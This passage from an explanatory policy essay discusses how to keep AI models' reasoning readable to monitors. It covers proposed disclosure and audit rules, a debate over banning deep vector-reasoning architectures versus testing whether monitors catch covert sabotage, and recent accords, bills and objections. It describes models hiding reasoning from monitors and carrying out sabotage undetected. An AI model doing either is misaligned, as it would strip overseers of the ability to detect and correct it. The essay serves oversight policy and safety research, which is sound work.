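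Under the second part, companies would publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months and after any large increase in depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check the company's account, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests testing whether monitors still catch models that testers have prompted or trained to misbehave covertly. In a more demanding exercise, auditors would have to work out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model and why.

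Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also asks companies for some indication of how much they invest in these designs, such as the share of their research computing power and staff.

The proposal contains no ban, so a company could comply and still build a model that reasons entirely in vectors, as long as it said so. This makes the proposal easier to accept. The proposal would give governments and rivals time to respond, but it wouldn't prevent a race on its own.

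### Whether to restrict designs or results

People who want a binding rule disagree about what it should restrict. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum post, proposes regulating results. Companies could use a model internally only if it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Testers would first have to make a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, and the monitor could use any interpretability tool the company uses in practice.

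People who disagree about whether a model's vectors can be read could still accept the rule. A company that believes it can read them would get the chance to prove it. If its model failed the test, the company could improve its monitor or go back to a more readable design. Unlike a ban on certain architectures, the rule would also cover ordinary transformers that became harder to monitor as they grew.

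A reply to the post argues for restricting architecture as well. By the time a company can run the test, it has already paid for the model and badly wants to use it. Staff would argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether a quick fix had solved the problem, and they would nearly always face pressure to use the model. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run. Tests also cover only misbehaviour people already know to look for, whereas written reasoning sometimes reveals problems nobody expected.

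According to the reply, a new design may also do little harm at first but make hidden reasoning grow faster. Suppose models can do 3-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning, as GPT-5.5 roughly could, and this horizon doubles every 12 months with the old design and every 8 months with the new one. After a year, the horizons are 6 and 8.5 minutes, and current estimates are far too uncertain to detect that difference. After three years, the horizons are 24 and 68 minutes, and by then the company may have built several generations of products on the new design.

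The post's author answers that it is easier to get a design removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence of harm. That is plausible if the harm shows up quickly, but much less so if it builds up as in this example. A practical advantage of limiting architecture is that a company can check compliance before training starts. Another commenter thinks designs with unlimited hidden depth are less likely to arrive than ordinary models with unreadable reasoning, and puts the chance that these designs become a problem at about 25%. The commenter still favours banning them because they could be far more dangerous and can be defined precisely.

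The two rules therefore work best together. A limit on depth would prevent the largest change, and tests of monitoring would detect the gradual decline that the limit can't stop.

### Calls for law and what anyone has adopted

The dispute over Astra produced several calls for a binding standard. The policy analyst Dean Ball complained that people were debating complex technical claims on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing about a public company's finances without audited accounts, and called for legislation establishing independent audits and technical assessments of AI companies. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that companies' voluntary safety frameworks should develop into widely mandated requirements for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an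 industry-wide monitorability standard with careful technical specifications. Korbak said he would love the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model.

No company or government appears to have adopted such a rule. OpenAI comes closest. It wrote in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't name the limit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had crossed it.

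Developers' reporting is also incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that cover how natural and faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. OpenAI has signed the code in full. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations and safety measures, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could receive monitorability results through these reports, but the reporting requirement doesn't limit hidden reasoning. Inputs and outputs would also reveal little about a model that did most of its reasoning in vectors.

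In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control they agreed to: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The published steps include monitoring models' alignment but nothing about architecture or readable reasoning, though an auditor could still decide to examine both.

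A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July would go further. It would require transparency and outside audits from leading developers, and let the Department of Commerce suspend the use of a model in an emergency (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). Those powers could support a rule on monitorability if regulators chose to write one.

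Voluntary promises have a poor recent record. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened important safety commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades them. The institute's highest grade in July was a C+, for Anthropic. A promise to avoid cheaper designs would face at least as much commercial pressure.

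Competition law could prevent companies from cooperating even if they wanted to. Agreeing not to use a more efficient architecture means agreeing to offer customers a worse or more expensive product. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss slowing down together. The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards, which might serve as such a waiver, though no court has confirmed this.

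### Objections to preserving readability by rule

The most obvious drawback of a restriction is the performance companies would give up. SMELT estimates that looping saves 7–18% of training compute, or $70–180 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion. A strict rule against reusing any layers would forfeit roughly that saving, and the safety gain would be small because looped designs add little depth. A limit on total depth could allow them and forbid only much deeper designs. How much performance that limit would sacrifice is unknown, since nobody has published results for a large model with unlimited vector feedback. In small models, the advantage of such feedback at equal computing power was around 10%.

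Any estimate of the cost will also go out of date. A rule that costs 10% today might cost 50% after a breakthrough, and the companies and countries that had agreed to it would then have the most reason to withdraw. One *Policy Options* co-author was less convinced by the end of the project than at the start. On this view, preserving written reasoning is probably still worthwhile, but the risk that policies backfire seems real.

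Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that public details about how companies train and run their best models help others catch up, so only an extraordinary public interest should justify disclosing them. Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest is strong enough. A single figure for depth reveals very little, but readers may need some explanation to interpret it. Part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth, for example, came from a harmless balancing procedure. An auditor sworn to secrecy could supply the explanation without publishing the design.

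The auditor would still have to know that the figure was true. Redwood suggests auditors could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, if staff also have a way to report false statements. This is cheap and protects secrets, but it works only if enough employees know about every prototype and are willing to speak. It might work at a company whose own researchers worry about the issue, as many at OpenAI do. It would be much less convincing between rival countries. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance now, before they agree on any rule.

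Training one model on another's output creates another gap. A company could train an opaque model, use its answers to teach an ordinary transformer, and release only the transformer, which would have low depth. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the transformer might inherit dangerous skills it couldn't have learned alone. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

Achiam's more basic objection is that the readability of the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that any strategy that depends on it will eventually fail. He considers past efforts to protect that readability worthwhile, but opposes making it a principle for the whole industry. He says efforts to make models understandable should go far beyond the chain of thought.

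Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that "things will break eventually" is no reason to break them early, while they are still useful and nothing can replace them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Achiam about the fragility but thought it would be insane to remove the scaffolding before having something better. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability, and said losing it would be a major tragedy.

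Achiam's prediction could be right without supporting his conclusion. If written reasoning remains useful for three more years, researchers can use that time to improve the tools meant to replace it. His warning about the danger of relying on written reasoning is more convincing. A company could obey a limit on depth, keep its models' reasoning in English, and feel reassured by both while the text became steadily less informative. Astra's results suggest that this can happen within one generation of models.

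A rule that lapses once something better exists would meet part of his objection. The Frontier Model Forum's norm is already such a rule, since it applies only until interpretability gives similar insight, but the Forum doesn't explain how to tell when that has happened. The sabotage test from the forum post could help. A company that wanted to use an opaque design would have to show that its monitor, reading the model's vectors, catches at least as much as one that reads the written reasoning of an equally capable transformer.
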